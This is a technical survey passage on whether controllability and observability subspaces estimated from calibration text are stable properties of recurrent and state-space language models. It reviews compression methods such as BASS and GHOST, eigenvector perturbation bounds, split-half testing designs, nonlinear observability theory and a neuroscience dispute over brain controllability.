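The available results come from compression and suggest that keeping a fixed set of channels works fairly well. Nazari and Rusch removed about half of the key channels (the coordinates that tokens write to and read from) in recurrent models with up to 7 billion parameters and in a hybrid, Qwen3.5 9B. Perplexity often rose only modestly. They kept the same channels for every input, so they could not measure how much choosing channels by context would have helped.

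Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STEPQuant*, stored the recurrent states of two hybrids, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi-Linear, in fewer bits. To decide where precision mattered, they scored each row of the state by

$$\omega_i = \mathbb{E}\big[(A_t^\top q_t)_i^2\big],$$

where $q_t$ is the vector that reads the state. This is the diagonal of an observability Gramian with a horizon of one position, averaged over calibration data. Storing high-scoring rows in only 4 bits generally increased perplexity more than doing the same to low-scoring ones.

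Yao and colleagues computed the scores from 32 passages of encyclopaedia text and kept them fixed. With about 6 bits per number, Qwen3.8-27B averaged 80.59% on seven reasoning and coding benchmarks, compared with 80.60% at full precision, so an average over one kind of text was good enough for quite different tasks. Pruning would be a harder test, because this method keeps every row and adjusts its scale to the row's current size. If a row becomes more important in a new context, its content is still available, though less precise.

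## Do estimates from different data agree?

Two sets of calibration data can give different subspaces because either set contains too little text, which makes its estimate depend on the particular sentences included. The subspaces can also differ because the network uses different directions for the two kinds of text. Adding more text of each kind reduces the first difference but not the second.

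Let $W_a$ be the average Gramian that unlimited text from context $a$ would give, and let $E_a$ be the sampling error in its estimate $\widehat W_a$. Then

$$\widehat W_a-\widehat W_b=(W_a-W_b)+(E_a-E_b).$$

A Gramian has sampling error in this sense only when it is used to represent a whole document or a kind of text. A time-varying Gramian computed from exact Jacobians at one position describes only that run, so it has none.

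### How far an error can turn a subspace

A theorem that Davis and Kahan proved in 1970 uses the eigenvalue gap at the cutoff to limit the angle between two leading subspaces. The form that statisticians usually quote requires a gap between the eigenvalues of one matrix and those of the other. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, derived a version that needs a gap in only one of the two. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives it for the largest principal angle between the leading $r$-dimensional subspaces:

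$$\sin\theta_{\max}\le\frac{2\,\lVert\widehat W-W\rVert}{\lambda_r-\lambda_{r+1}} .$$

Here $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_{r+1}$ are eigenvalues of $W$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference. With an error of 0.05, a gap of 1 limits the angle to about 6 degrees and a gap of 0.2 limits it to 30 degrees. A gap of 0.05 gives a bound of 2 on the sine, which does not limit the angle because a sine never exceeds 1.

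An example adapted from Yu and colleagues shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. If $W=\mathrm{diag}(3,\,1)$ and $\widehat W=\mathrm{diag}(1.99,\,2)$, the error is 1.01, just over half the gap, yet the leading direction turns by 90 degrees. The bound can also be large when the subspace has not moved. For example, adding 0.05 to every eigenvalue leaves every direction unchanged, but the bound is large if the gap is small.

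A single direction is harder to estimate than a subspace because it needs an eigenvalue gap on both sides. Suppose the eigenvalues are 5, 1.02, 1.00 and 0.2, and the error is again 0.05. The second direction could point almost anywhere within the plane it shares with the third, and the bound does not restrict it. The three-dimensional leading subspace contains that whole plane and can turn by at most 7 degrees. A cutoff after two directions would split the plane, and the bound would no longer limit how far the subspace could turn.

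### How BASS estimates a Gramian

The most detailed calibration tests on a selective model come from Shang and colleagues, who developed a compression method called BASS for trained Mamba-2 models. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on four sequences of 1,024 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and record the write map $B_t$ and read map $C_t$ in each layer.
2. Average their outer products over all $T=4{,}096$ positions: $$W_c=\frac1T\sum_{t}B_tB_t^\top,\qquad W_o=\frac1T\sum_{t}C_tC_t^\top .$$
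3. Factor these matrices as $L_cL_c^\top$ and $L_oL_o^\top$, and compute the singular value decomposition $L_o^\top L_c=U\Sigma V^\top$. The first $r$ columns of $L_cV$ span the subspace to keep, and the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for it.
4. Replace the state $H_t$ with $H_tQ$, the write map with $Q^\top B_t$ and the read map with $Q^\top C_t$.

Because all coordinates of a Mamba-2 head decay at the same rate, perplexity stays exactly the same when $Q$ keeps all 128 dimensions. Keeping only 64 raised perplexity by 4.2% on average across five models.

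The choice of subspace strongly affects perplexity. In the 130-million-parameter model, a random 64-dimensional subspace raised perplexity by 79%, compared with 7.2% for BASS. The leading eigenvectors of $W_c$ alone raised it by 7.4%, and those of $W_o$ alone by 10.0%.

The averages in step 2 ignore the order of the tokens, as do the averaged frozen Gramians in the two-token example. They also ignore the decay between tokens and differences between texts. These omissions matter less if the aim is an average Gramian and the decay is constant. If the decay $a$ is fixed and the statistics of the write maps do not change over the text, the time-varying Gramian averages to $W_c/(1-a^2)$, which has the same eigenvectors as $W_c$.

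In a trained model, however, the decay can depend on the same tokens as the write map. Suppose tokens P and Q alternate. P keeps 90% of the state and writes to the first coordinate, while Q keeps 10% and writes to the second. The next token therefore keeps only 10% of what P writes but 90% of what Q writes. The time-varying Gramian averages 0.51 for the first coordinate and 0.91 for the second, whereas BASS would assign 0.5 to both. BASS also uses one estimate for all heads that share write and read maps, although each head has its own decay. Shang and colleagues describe their matrices as an empirical analogue of the Gramians, not exact Gramians.

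### Unstable directions, partly stable subspaces

Shang and colleagues then re-estimated the subspace from the validation part of WikiText-2, from 16 training sequences instead of four and, as a control, from the test text itself. The retained 64-dimensional subspaces had an overlap of 0.76 to 0.91 with the original, compared with 0.50 for random subspaces. At 32 dimensions, the overlap was 0.67 to 0.88, compared with 0.25 for random subspaces. However, the largest principal angles reached 85 to 90 degrees.

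The paper describes the identity of the subspace as unstable, referring to individual directions, but elsewhere describes its span as stable, referring to the subspace as a whole. Two subspaces that shared 58 of their 64 dimensions exactly and were perpendicular in the other six would have an overlap of 0.91. An overlap of 0.76 corresponds to about 49 shared dimensions and 15 perpendicular ones. The largest angle can therefore be 90 degrees even when most of the subspace agrees, but "stable" is a generous description at the low end of the range.

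The directions that differ seem to matter little for average prediction. Shang and colleagues found the large angles in the tail of the Hankel spectrum, where the values are small and nearly equal. The first eight balanced directions account for 86 to 90% of the sum of squared Hankel singular values, and the first 32 account for about 96%. The spectra also agreed closely. In the first layer, the three largest values were 6.21, 0.24 and 0.075 with one data source and 5.83, 0.22 and 0.072 with another.

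Yu and colleagues also give a bound for singular vectors, which helps to explain this pattern. For an error $\varepsilon$ in the matrix $L_o^\top L_c$ and a single leading vector, it is

$$\sin\theta\le\frac{2(2\sigma_1+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon}{\sigma_1^2-\sigma_2^2} .$$

If the values above are singular values, an error of 0.05 rotates the first column of $V$ by at most 2 degrees. For the plane of the first two columns, the denominator is $\sigma_2^2-\sigma_3^2$, which is only 0.05, and the bound exceeds 20. Because the first value is much larger than the others, the first direction is easy to estimate, but the numerator stays large for every later cutoff.

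One result from Shang and colleagues does not fit this account. They report that the Hankel operator they keep changed between sources by an amount comparable to its own size, and they attribute this to the nearly equal values in the tail. In a layer like the first, rotating the tail directions would change the operator by less than a tenth, because the leading value is much larger than those in the tail. So some layers must have a much flatter spectrum, or their leading directions must also have changed.

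The next table shows how much the choice of calibration text affected the increase in perplexity.

| Calibration text | 130M, 64 kept | 130M, 32 kept | 1.3B, 64 kept | 1.3B, 32 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 4 sequences | 7.18% | 25.38% | 5.06% | 22.75% |
| Training, 8 sequences | 7.38% | 27.09% | 4.89% | 22.02% |
| Validation, 4 sequences | 8.18% | 33.06% | 5.00% | 22.34% |
| The test text itself | 3.50% | 13.96% | 1.02% | 8.95% |

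Apart from the last row, the performance losses agree to within about one percentage point when half of the state remains. When a quarter remains, the small model's performance loss varies by nearly eight points, while the larger model's hardly changes.

Perplexity can also stay almost the same when a model's recall changes greatly. In another experiment, Shang and colleagues divided the same total number of dimensions among the layers of the 130M model in different ways and tested whether it could repeat a five-digit number hidden in a 512-token text. Two allocations had perplexities of 29.20 and 28.67, but recall was 8% with one and 52% with the other. The layers that recall depended on had unusually flat spectra, so their subspaces may be the hardest to estimate. The calibration tests did not measure recall, so they do not show whether different calibration texts preserve it equally well.

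### What the leaked text shows

Calibrating on the test text halved the drop in performance in the 130M model and cut it by 80% in the 1.3B model. Shang and colleagues ran this comparison as a control for leakage and excluded it from their results, but it is also relevant to context dependence, because a subspace fitted to one text can work much better on that text than a general one.

This gain does not prove that the network uses different directions in different contexts. Directions chosen to fit particular tokens should do better on those tokens even if all the text came from one uniform source, just as a regression fits its own data better than new data. The gain therefore reflects both real features of the text and chance features of the sample.

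Too little data for the general average is probably not the main cause, since doubling the training text hardly changed the result. The gain comes from fitting the test text, but the experiment does not measure how much of that fit would carry over to the next paragraph of the same article. Calibrating on the first half of each article and testing on the second would measure this. In Bhattacharya's similar test on Mamba modes, most of the advantage disappeared.

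The leaked subspace also shows that overlap is a limited measure. It overlapped the original by at least 0.76, as did those from the other sources, but its cost was half as high. Two subspaces can share most of their dimensions and still differ in directions that matter for a particular text.

Every calibration set came from WikiText-2, so the overlaps measure agreement between samples of encyclopaedia text. They provide little evidence about whether the same subspace would suit code or conversation.

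Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the effect of calibration sequence length. Shang and colleagues replaced the four sequences of 1,024 tokens with 128 sequences of 128 tokens. Although this gave them four times as much text, the performance loss rose from 7.18% to 8.14% in the 130M model with 64 dimensions, and from 25.38% to 35.25% with 32. It also rose in the 370M and 1.3B models.

Short sequences contain only positions near the start of a text, while the evaluation used segments of 1,024 tokens. In the first layer, the write and read maps depend only on the last few tokens, but in higher layers they also depend on what the layers below have retained from earlier text. The result therefore suggests that the typical directions change with the amount of preceding text.

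### GHOST and a swap of calibration data

The method in *GHOST*, which Menezes and Kyrillidis developed for Mamba-2, is a diagonal version of the same idea. It scores coordinate $i$ of the state by

$$S_i=\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\big(H_{t,i}^2\,C_{t,i}^2\big)},$$

where the mean runs over positions, sequences, heads and the rows of the state. The squared state stands in for controllability and the squared read map for observability with a horizon of one output. The method then removes the coordinates with the lowest scores, one layer at a time, and updates the inputs to the next layer as it goes.

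GHOST estimates 128 scores for each group of heads, while each Gramian in BASS has 8,256 distinct entries, so GHOST should need less data. Menezes and Kyrillidis found that it needed very little. When they removed half of the state from the 1.3B model, perplexity was 14.28 with eight calibration samples and 14.23 with 128. Perplexity was 14.27 when they calibrated on 128-token sequences and tested on 2,048-token ones.

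They also tested the WikiText-2 calibration on programming and mathematics, but these results are hard to interpret. Accuracy on the programming test fell from 6.71% to 5.49%, a difference of two problems out of 164. On the four-choice mathematics test, the pruned model scored 25.66% and the full model 21.43%, both close to guessing.

Bhattacharya tested the effect of calibration data more directly by running GHOST once with its default WikiText-2 data and once with 96 windows of prose, code and technical writing. The test text came from the same three domains.

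| Model | Full state | GHOST, default data | GHOST, three domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 130M | 12.30 | 13.98 | 13.86 |
| Mamba-2 780M | 8.07 | 8.77 | 8.71 |

Calibrating on matching domains removed only 7 to 9% of the increase in perplexity, so the source of the data made little difference to perplexity when GHOST chose one fixed set of coordinates at this budget. Bhattacharya compared the perplexities but not the sets, so GHOST may have chosen different coordinates each time.

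Bhattacharya also found that GHOST's released code removes nothing when the optimised Mamba kernels are installed, because the code that collects the calibration statistics never runs. A stability test on such a machine would therefore show perfect agreement between any two calibration sets. Bhattacharya forced the code to use the slower path and checked that half of the state was zero.

The agreement may not hold at tighter budgets. When Shang and colleagues kept a quarter of the state in the 1.3B model, GHOST raised perplexity by 106% with one calibration protocol and 62% with another. A second draw of data under the latter protocol gave 63%. Although GHOST is stable at half the state, it was less accurate than BASS in the 130M model, raising perplexity by 12.5% compared with 8.2% for BASS with its worst calibration set.

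### Split halves, then pairs of contexts

Unlike these tests, a split-half design can separate sampling error from a real effect of context. It tests whether estimates from different contexts disagree more than two estimates from the same context do.

1. Decide what counts as a context, such as one document or one kind of text, and fix the horizon and the number of dimensions $r$.
2. Divide the data from each context into two halves of equal size and estimate a Gramian from each half.
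3. Compute the overlap between the two halves of each context.
4. Compute the overlap between a half from one context and a half from another, so that every comparison uses the same amount of text.
5. Repeat with two and four times as much data.

The Gramians can also be compared before choosing a cutoff, which avoids the problem of small eigenvalue gaps. Let $d_{ab}^2$ be the average squared Frobenius distance between a half from $a$ and a half from $b$, and let $d_{aa}^2$ be the squared distance between the two halves of $a$. If the sampling errors are independent and average to zero, then in expectation

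$$\lVert W_a-W_b\rVert_F^2=d_{ab}^2-\tfrac12\big(d_{aa}^2+d_{bb}^2\big).$$

For example, if the squared distance is 0.04 within each context and 0.13 between them, the difference between contexts accounts for the remaining 0.09, a distance of 0.3. If the eigenvalue gap at the cutoff is 1, this difference can rotate the subspace by at most 37 degrees.

| Overlap within a context | Overlap between contexts | Likely explanation |
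|---|---|---|
| High | Equally high | The contexts use similar directions |
| High | Clearly lower | The directions depend on context |
| Low, but rises with more text | Low | Too little text |
| Low, and barely rises | Low | Nearly equal eigenvalues at the cutoff, or changes within the context |

How to split the data depends on how a context is defined. If a context is a kind of text, whole documents can be assigned to the two halves at random. If it is a single document, the first and second halves may differ by more than sampling error, because the modes that matter in Mamba can change within a few hundred tokens. Assigning short blocks alternately to the two halves gives each a similar mix of material. But neighbouring blocks share words and, with a long horizon, some past inputs, so the halves will agree too closely. Reporting both kinds of split would show how much the result depends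 on this choice.

The overlaps of 0.76 to 0.91 for BASS can serve as a rough baseline for encyclopaedia text. An overlap of 0.85 between a subspace from code and one from Wikipedia would not be evidence that the two differ. An overlap of 0.60 would be well outside the baseline, if both estimates used the same number of tokens.

### Comparing networks with different coordinates

Principal angles require a common set of coordinates. Two training runs of the same architecture do not have one, because unit 5 in one network has no particular relation to unit 5 in the other. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, compare such networks by first finding the rotation that best aligns them. They fit a linear model with matrices $A_i$ and $B_i$ to the recorded states and inputs of each network $i$, form the controllability matrix $K_i=[B_i,\ A_iB_i,\ \dots,\ A_i^{T-1}B_i]$, and compute

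$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\lVert RK_1-K_2\rVert_F^2 .$$

If $K_2K_1^\top$ has the singular value decomposition $USV^\top$, the best rotation or reflection is $R=UV^\top$. Comparing the Gramians $K_iK_i^\top$ this way would compare only their eigenvalues, because a rotation can always line up their eigenvectors. The columns of $K_i$ contain more information because each is the response to a particular input at a particular delay.

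Huang and colleagues applied the method to 15 recurrent networks they had trained to steer a simulated fly towards the source of an odour. The five most successful networks responded to input similarly to one another but differently from five that never reached the source. Internal dynamics did not differ significantly between the two groups.

InputDSA is unsuitable for comparing two contexts within one network, because its alignment would remove the rotation that the comparison is meant to detect. For example, if a Mamba-2 head wrote along one axis in the first text and along a perpendicular axis in the second, with the same decay, the InputDSA distance would be zero.

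The method also assumes that the input adds to the state, whereas a gate multiplies the two, and fitting one linear model to a whole recording averages over operating points. Mai and Clarke (2026) had trouble with the fitting procedure itself when they studied 100 networks with fixed, random recurrent weights in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*. The procedure that Huang and colleagues recommend for partly observed systems was numerically unstable and gave distances above one million, so Mai and Clarke used a simpler regression.

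Even with an accurate fit, allowing only rotations and reflections can be too strict. DSA, the older method that InputDSA extends, also aligns fitted state-transition matrices using only rotations and reflections. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026) show in *Beyond DSA* that it can separate two systems that differ only by a relabelling of their states, and can also match systems that are not equivalent. The first problem carries over to InputDSA. Measuring the activity of one network unit on a scale ten times finer changes none of the network's outputs, but the distance between the original and rescaled networks would no longer be zero.

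## How stable must an estimate be to count as a property of the network?

Two estimates of a subspace never agree exactly, so calling a subspace a property of the network requires a standard for how much disagreement to allow. A strict standard requires the same subspace in every context within a stated range. A second treats the rule that turns a context into a subspace as the property, since the weights fix that rule. A third lets the subspace change as long as the spectrum, or the effect on the network's behaviour, stays the same. A fourth option is to return to the yes-or-no definitions of control theory, which already cover all inputs.

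### Layers whose weights settle the matter

In a layer with fixed $A$, $B$ and $C$, there is no context for the Gramians to depend on. If $A$ is diagonal with real entries $\lambda_i$, the formulas that Chahine and colleagues use give them directly:

$$(W_c)_{ij}=\frac{(BB^\top)_{ij}}{1-\lambda_i\lambda_j},\qquad (W_o)_{ij}=\frac{(C^\top C)_{ij}}{1-\lambda_i\lambda_j}.$$

Chahine and colleagues used this to shrink time-invariant layers early in training, without any calibration text. On an image-classification task, they cut the state from 384 dimensions to about 57, and the reduced network reached 84.4% accuracy. The full network reached 86.5%, and one that started with the smaller state reached 78.2%.

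The formulas assume inputs are equally strong in every direction and independent across positions. Real inputs are neither, so the weights determine where inputs could drive the state but not where a given text drives it.

As in any linear system, the leading directions still depend on how the state is scaled, although the Hankel singular values do not. For example, if $W_c=\mathrm{diag}(4,\,1)$, multiplying the second coordinate by 3 changes $W_c$ to $\mathrm{diag}(4,\,9)$ and rotates the leading direction by 90 degrees.

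Trained networks can differ in this way. In Mamba-1, linear projections of the layer's input produce the write and read maps. If we triple the weights that produce one entry of the write map and divide those for the matching entry of the read map by 3, every output stays the same on every text, but the leading controllable directions can change.

One way to remove this dependence is to measure an edit relative to how widely inputs spread the state in the direction of the edit. With $W_c$ as the measure of spread, the observability Gramian becomes $W_c^{1/2}W_oW_c^{1/2}$, whose eigenvalues are the squared Hankel singular values. Someone who adds a vector of fixed length to the stored state still needs the original coordinates and should report them with the subspace.

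### One subspace for every declared context

The practical reason to require a single subspace is that an engineer can compute it once and then use it to compress, monitor or edit the network on any text in the range. The claim that a network meets this requirement is also easy to refute, because one context with a clearly different subspace is enough. Subspaces that differ only by sampling error must count as the same, since the BASS subspaces overlapped by only 0.76 to 0.91 between samples of encyclopaedia text.

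The main objection is that the result of the test depends on the range of inputs. Most networks would pass if the range were a few similar paragraphs, but few would if it included all possible text. A researcher can therefore make a subspace look stable by declaring a narrow range, or unstable by adding one unusual kind of input.

Pooling seems to avoid the problem by finding one subspace that covers all the contexts. If context $a$ has observability Gramian $W_a$ and makes up a share $p_a$ of the data, the pooled Gramian satisfies

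$$x^\top \overline W x=\sum_a p_a\,x^\top W_a x .$$

No term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if every term with a positive share is zero. A direction is therefore unobservable in the pool only if it is unobservable in each context. The same argument applies to controllability.

This guarantee fails when the spectrum is truncated at an energy threshold. Suppose the output depends only on direction 1 in 99 contexts out of 100, and only on direction 2 in the remaining one, with equal energy each time. The pooled Gramian is $\mathrm{diag}(0.99,\,0.01)$, so a 95% threshold removes direction 2. The average loss is only 1%, but the loss is 100% in the one context that uses direction 2. Keeping direction 2 requires a threshold above 99%, and keeping a direction that matters in one context per thousand requires a threshold above 99.9%. A real example is the modifier plane in the sentiment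 GRU, which carries little variance but which the task depends on.

Pooling also gives more weight to contexts with large outputs. If the rare context's outputs were ten times larger, its energy would be a hundred times larger, and direction 2 would hold just over half of the total. Dividing each Gramian by its trace before pooling gives every context the same total energy, but the cut can still remove rare directions.

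A stricter alternative is a single matrix that bounds the response in all contexts. Chahine and colleagues describe the condition for input-dependent layers, which for observability is

$$A(u)^\top M A(u)-M+C(u)^\top C(u)\preceq 0\quad\text{for every input }u,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Adding up the inequality over positions shows that an edit $x$ can never change the outputs by a total squared amount above $x^\top Mx$, whatever text follows.

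In the earlier two-token example, $M=\mathrm{diag}(5.26,\,1.33)$ meets the condition. A unit edit to the second mode can therefore add at most 1.33, including the output at the current position, and an endless run of token Q reaches this limit. For a unit edit to both modes at once, the bound is 6.6, but no text can produce more than 5.26.

Chahine and colleagues consider a shared matrix too constraining in practice, and such a matrix may not exist. They therefore average $A$, $B$ and $C$ over inputs and compute the Gramians of the average system. They warn that this system may not be stable, controllable or observable even if the original is. For example, read entries that change sign between contexts can cancel in the average, as signed gradients can when averaged over a corpus.

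Their test on Mamba does not show whether the averaged directions were the right ones. They reduced the state from 128 dimensions to about 12 while training on film reviews, and accuracy remained competitive. But removing random dimensions worked about as well on average, though less consistently, and accuracy depended little on state size.

### The rule that turns a context into a subspace

A subspace that changes can still follow a fixed rule. The slope of a curve changes from point to point, but the formula for the slope is a property of the curve. Likewise, the weights of a gated network exactly determine the Jacobians, and therefore the Gramians, for any input sequence and starting state. On this view, it is not a defect of the sentiment GRU that "not" changes its response to the next word. The GRU's rule is also compact, since three numbers computed from its state predicted 98% of the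 change in the input Jacobian across modifier words.

The objection is that every network has such a rule by definition. Computing a new Gramian for each text follows the rule perfectly, but we learn nothing that applies to the next text. The claim is informative only if a short description of the context predicts the subspace on new data.

A researcher can test this by predicting the subspace of held-out contexts from a few features, such as the last ten tokens or the running sentiment score. The prediction should overlap the measured subspace more than the pooled subspace does. The choice of features matters, since Bhattacharya found that knowing a text's domain barely helped choose which modes to keep.

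Predicting the Gramian is safer than predicting its leading directions, because the finite-horizon Gramian of a smooth network changes smoothly with the gate values, while its leading eigenvectors can jump when two eigenvalues cross.

### Stable spectra and stable effects

Someone who wants to compress a network may not care which basis the method finds. In the BASS experiments, the Hankel spectra from different calibration texts agreed closely even though some directions turned by almost 90 degrees, and compression often raised perplexity by similar amounts. Requiring the individual directions to match would reject an estimate that is good enough for compression.

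Spectra are also easier to estimate than eigenvectors. By Weyl's theorem, which Chahine and colleagues use to follow Hankel singular values through training, an error in a symmetric matrix moves each eigenvalue by at most the error's largest absolute eigenvalue, however close together the eigenvalues are. Eigenvectors, however, become unstable when the gap between eigenvalues is small. Since a spectrum's stability is partly a consequence of this theorem, it provides little evidence that the eigenvectors are stable.

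The spectrum also can't be used to locate an edit, since the directions can change while the eigenvalues stay the same. Stable behaviour is a similarly limited criterion, because it depends on which behaviour is measured. For example, compressed models with similar perplexity can differ widely in recall.

### Observability over all inputs

A nonlinear system is observable if every pair of different states is distinguishable, meaning that at least one input sequence leads to different outputs from the two states. Because this definition covers all input sequences, whether a network is observable depends only on its weights, not on any particular text.

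A particular input may still fail to separate two states. In the two-token example, a run of P never reveals the second mode and a run of Q never reveals the first, but any text with both tokens reveals both. Sussmann called an input universal if it separates every pair of states that any input can separate. *Exponential stabilizability and observability at the target imply semiglobal exponential stabilizability* (2024) recounts his proof that systems with analytic equations always have universal inputs, and that universality is generic, meaning that typical inputs are universal.

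According to *Avoiding observability singularities in output feedback bilinear systems*, a generic system in which the input enters linearly also has some inputs that make it unobservable. Both results concern inputs that can vary continuously. A language model receives one of a finite set of word vectors at each position, so neither result guarantees that ordinary text is universal.

A linearised test of observability checks less than the full definition requires. *Geometric Aspects of Observability of Hypergraphs* (2024) distinguishes local, weak and global versions of nonlinear observability and notes that there is no easy general test like the rank condition for linear systems. The available algebraic test checks only whether a state can be distinguished from nearby states. For instance, if a network holds a number $h$ and outputs $h^2$, the output distinguishes 2 from 2.1 but not 2 from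 −2.

For ungated networks, the full question has a simple answer. Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks of the form $x_{t+1}=\sigma(Ax_t+Bu_t)$ and $y_t=Cx_t$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity such as tanh. They assumed that every unit receives input and that no two units have the same input weights, even after a change of sign. Such a network is observable exactly when it meets two conditions:

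- There is no group of units that the output ignores and that feed only one another.
- There is no direction in the state that affects neither the current output nor the next state.

If $A$ is invertible and every unit contributes to the output, both conditions hold. Albertini and Dai Pra survey this theory in *Recurrent Neural Networks*, along with the related questions of identifiability (whether a network's behaviour determines its weights) and minimality (whether a smaller network could behave the same way).

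A two-unit example shows that, even without a gate, the tanh can make the same edit to the state visible in the output under one input and invisible under another. Let $A$ be 0.5 times the identity, let the input weights be 1 and 2, and let the output be the sum of the two units. Without the tanh, the states $(0.5,\,-0.5)$ and $(0,\,0)$ give the same outputs for every input, because the differences between them always cancel in the sum. With the tanh, the outputs still match if the input stays at zero. But an input of 1 moves the units to different parts of the tanh curve, and the next outputs are 1.79 and 1.73, respectively.

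The tanh also removes the free rescaling in Mamba-1, since $\tanh(3x)$ is not $3\tanh(x)$. Albertini and Sontag show in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets* that, under similar conditions, an ungated network's behaviour determines its weights except for the order and signs of the units.

Attempts to extend these results to gated networks have made little progress. In *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018) argued that an LSTM's gates are observable in isolation, and that the older theorem applies to the network without its gates. They conceded that the cell state, which multiplies these parts together, is hard to analyse. A system can be unobservable even when each of its parts is observable. For example, if the output is the product of two stored numbers and the first is zero, the second cannot be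 inferred from the output.

Their restatement of the theorem also wrongly treats its two conditions as equivalent. If $A$ is zero and the output is the sum of two units, the output depends on both units, but the states $(1,\,0)$ and $(0,\,1)$ produce identical outputs forever.

Hasani and colleagues isolated single cells from trained LSTMs, fed each a step and a sine wave, and recorded the size and speed of the response. In networks trained on handwritten digits and carbon dioxide levels, removing the cells with the largest responses generally hurt performance most. In a network trained on protein sequences, removing any single cell made little difference. Isolating a cell removes the influence of other cells on its gates, so its response may differ in the full network.

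*Observability conditions for neural state-space models with eigenvalues and their roots of unity* (Gracyk, 2025) applies the rank tests for linear systems to Mamba and includes training penalties that push a layer towards observability. It treats $A$, $C$ and the timestep as fixed, which leaves out Mamba's selectivity and can give the wrong answer. For example, if two modes decay at the same rate and the read map is fixed at $(1,\,1)$, the direction $(1,\,-1)$ is unobservable. If another token's read map is $(1,\,-1)$, both directions become observable. In a Mamba-2 head, a fixed read map would leave only one direction in each row of the state observable.

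The main weakness of the yes-or-no answer is that it gives little information about a trained network. Almost any choice of weights satisfies Albertini and Sontag's conditions, so both trained and untrained networks will usually count as observable. The definition also does not account for strength, so a direction that changes the output by one billionth on one rare text is as observable as one that determines every word. Gracyk notes that rounding errors alone can make a matrix appear to have full rank.

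### A dispute about brains

Neuroscientists have argued over similar questions. In *Controllability of Brain Networks* (2014; journal version 2015), Gu, Pasqualetti and colleagues built linear models of the brain from scans of eight adults. Each model had 234 regions, connected in proportion to the nerve fibres between them. They computed the controllability Gramian with each region in turn as the only input. The smallest eigenvalues averaged $2.5\times10^{-23}$, while the largest were at least 1. They concluded that a single region can control the brain in theory, but that doing so is extremely hard in practice.

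They also ranked regions by average controllability, which is the trace of this Gramian, and by modal controllability, which is meant to measure how well a region can steer the brain to hard-to-reach states. They inferred from the rankings that different cognitive systems have different control roles.

Tu, Rocha and colleagues (2018), in *Warnings and caveats in brain controllability*, repeated the analysis on four other sets of scans. The smallest eigenvalues they found were slightly negative and statistically compatible with zero, so they could not confirm that one region could control the network. When they capped the input energy at $10^{10}$, they needed 46 to 52 regions to control a 110-region network.

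Like Gu and colleagues, Tu and colleagues found that average controllability rose with the strength of a region's connections and modal controllability fell. Their more damaging result was that both relationships persisted after they rewired the connections at random. They argued that these relationships follow largely from how the measures are defined and are not evidence of anything specific to the brain.

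Pasqualetti, Gu and Bassett replied in *RE* (2019) that a Gramian cannot have negative eigenvalues, so those values had to be numerical errors. They cited a proof that brain networks are controllable from any single region for almost all choices of connection weights. They also reported that brain networks differed clearly from eight kinds of random network when the weights of all the networks came from the same distribution.

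In *Brain Controllability*, Suweis, Tu and colleagues (2019) replied that only practical controllability matters. They showed that the result of the comparison depends on the weights chosen for the random networks. Different kinds of network had distinct controllability profiles with one set of parameters for the weight distribution, but not with another.

Pasqualetti and colleagues have the better argument on whether a network is controllable at all. Double-precision arithmetic has a relative error of about $10^{-16}$, so it cannot settle whether an eigenvalue near $10^{-23}$ is zero when the largest is 1, but a proof can. However, a result that holds for almost all weights does not depend on a brain's actual weights. Tu and colleagues are right that a claim about a specific network needs a comparison with random ones, and the rejoinder shows that the result of this comparison depends on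 how the random networks are generated.

In language models too, a subspace measure could be perfectly stable across texts because it reflects the architecture rather than anything the network learned. To check this, researchers can repeat the estimate on a network with random or shuffled weights and report how they chose those weights. Suweis and colleagues add that a controllability measure should predict something that simpler measures do not. For a hidden state, the obvious simpler measure is the variance along each direction on ordinary text.

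### When a linear ranking points the wrong way

A stable estimate can also incorrectly predict what an intervention will do. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, compared two rankings of the same nodes in 43 real networks of plants and pollinators. For the nonlinear ranking, they simulated a collapse of all the species, held one pollinator's population at a healthy level, and measured how easily the rest recovered. For the linear ranking, they replaced the ecological dynamics with a linear system on the same network and calculated how often each species belonged to a smallest set of nodes that could control that system.

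Highly connected species were usually the most useful for recovery but the least likely to appear in the linear control sets. In most of the networks, the ranking of species by usefulness for recovery was negatively correlated with their ranking by how often they appeared in these sets. In part of a yeast gene network, several genes that could not restore the system at all appeared in more than 80% of the linear control sets.

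This evidence supports a narrower claim than Jiang and Lai's title. Recovering from a collapse is a different goal from steering a system to any chosen state, so the rankings could differ even if each were correct for its purpose. The linear system was also artificial, not a linearisation of the ecological model, and the linear ranking did not use Gramians. Jiang and Lai acknowledge that they studied a special type of control and that no general method exists for nonlinear networks.

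Computing Gramians from a gated network's own Jacobians avoids the artificial model, but large edits still need to be tested in the real network, however well the linearised estimates agree with one another.

### "Can" needs one context, "cannot" needs all of them

One verified intervention on one text is enough to show that a direction can affect the output, regardless of averages, energy cutoffs or disagreement between calibration sets. Showing that it cannot requires finding no effect for every context, perturbation size and horizon in the declared range.

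Sampling can support only a weaker version of the negative claim. If a direction matters in 1% of contexts, a test on 100 randomly chosen contexts has a 37% chance of missing it ($0.99^{100}=0.37$). Bringing that chance below 5% takes 299 contexts. Even then, the result covers only the kind of text in the sample. A statement about every input needs a proof, for example from a shared bound $M$ or from the absence of any connection between a unit and the output.

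The same asymmetry applies to reachability and stability. One input sequence that drives the network to a state shows that the state is reachable, but no finite number of failed attempts shows that it is unreachable. Similarly, a subspace can be shown to move if its estimates in two contexts differ by clearly more than sampling error, but a claim that it never moves must hold for every pair of contexts.

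How much stability an estimate needs therefore depends on the claim.

| Claim | What has to hold across contexts |
|---|---|
| This direction can affect the output | Nothing beyond one verified case |
| This subspace is good enough for compression | The loss on new text, even if the basis changes |
| The network encodes a feature along this direction | The direction itself, in stated coordinates |
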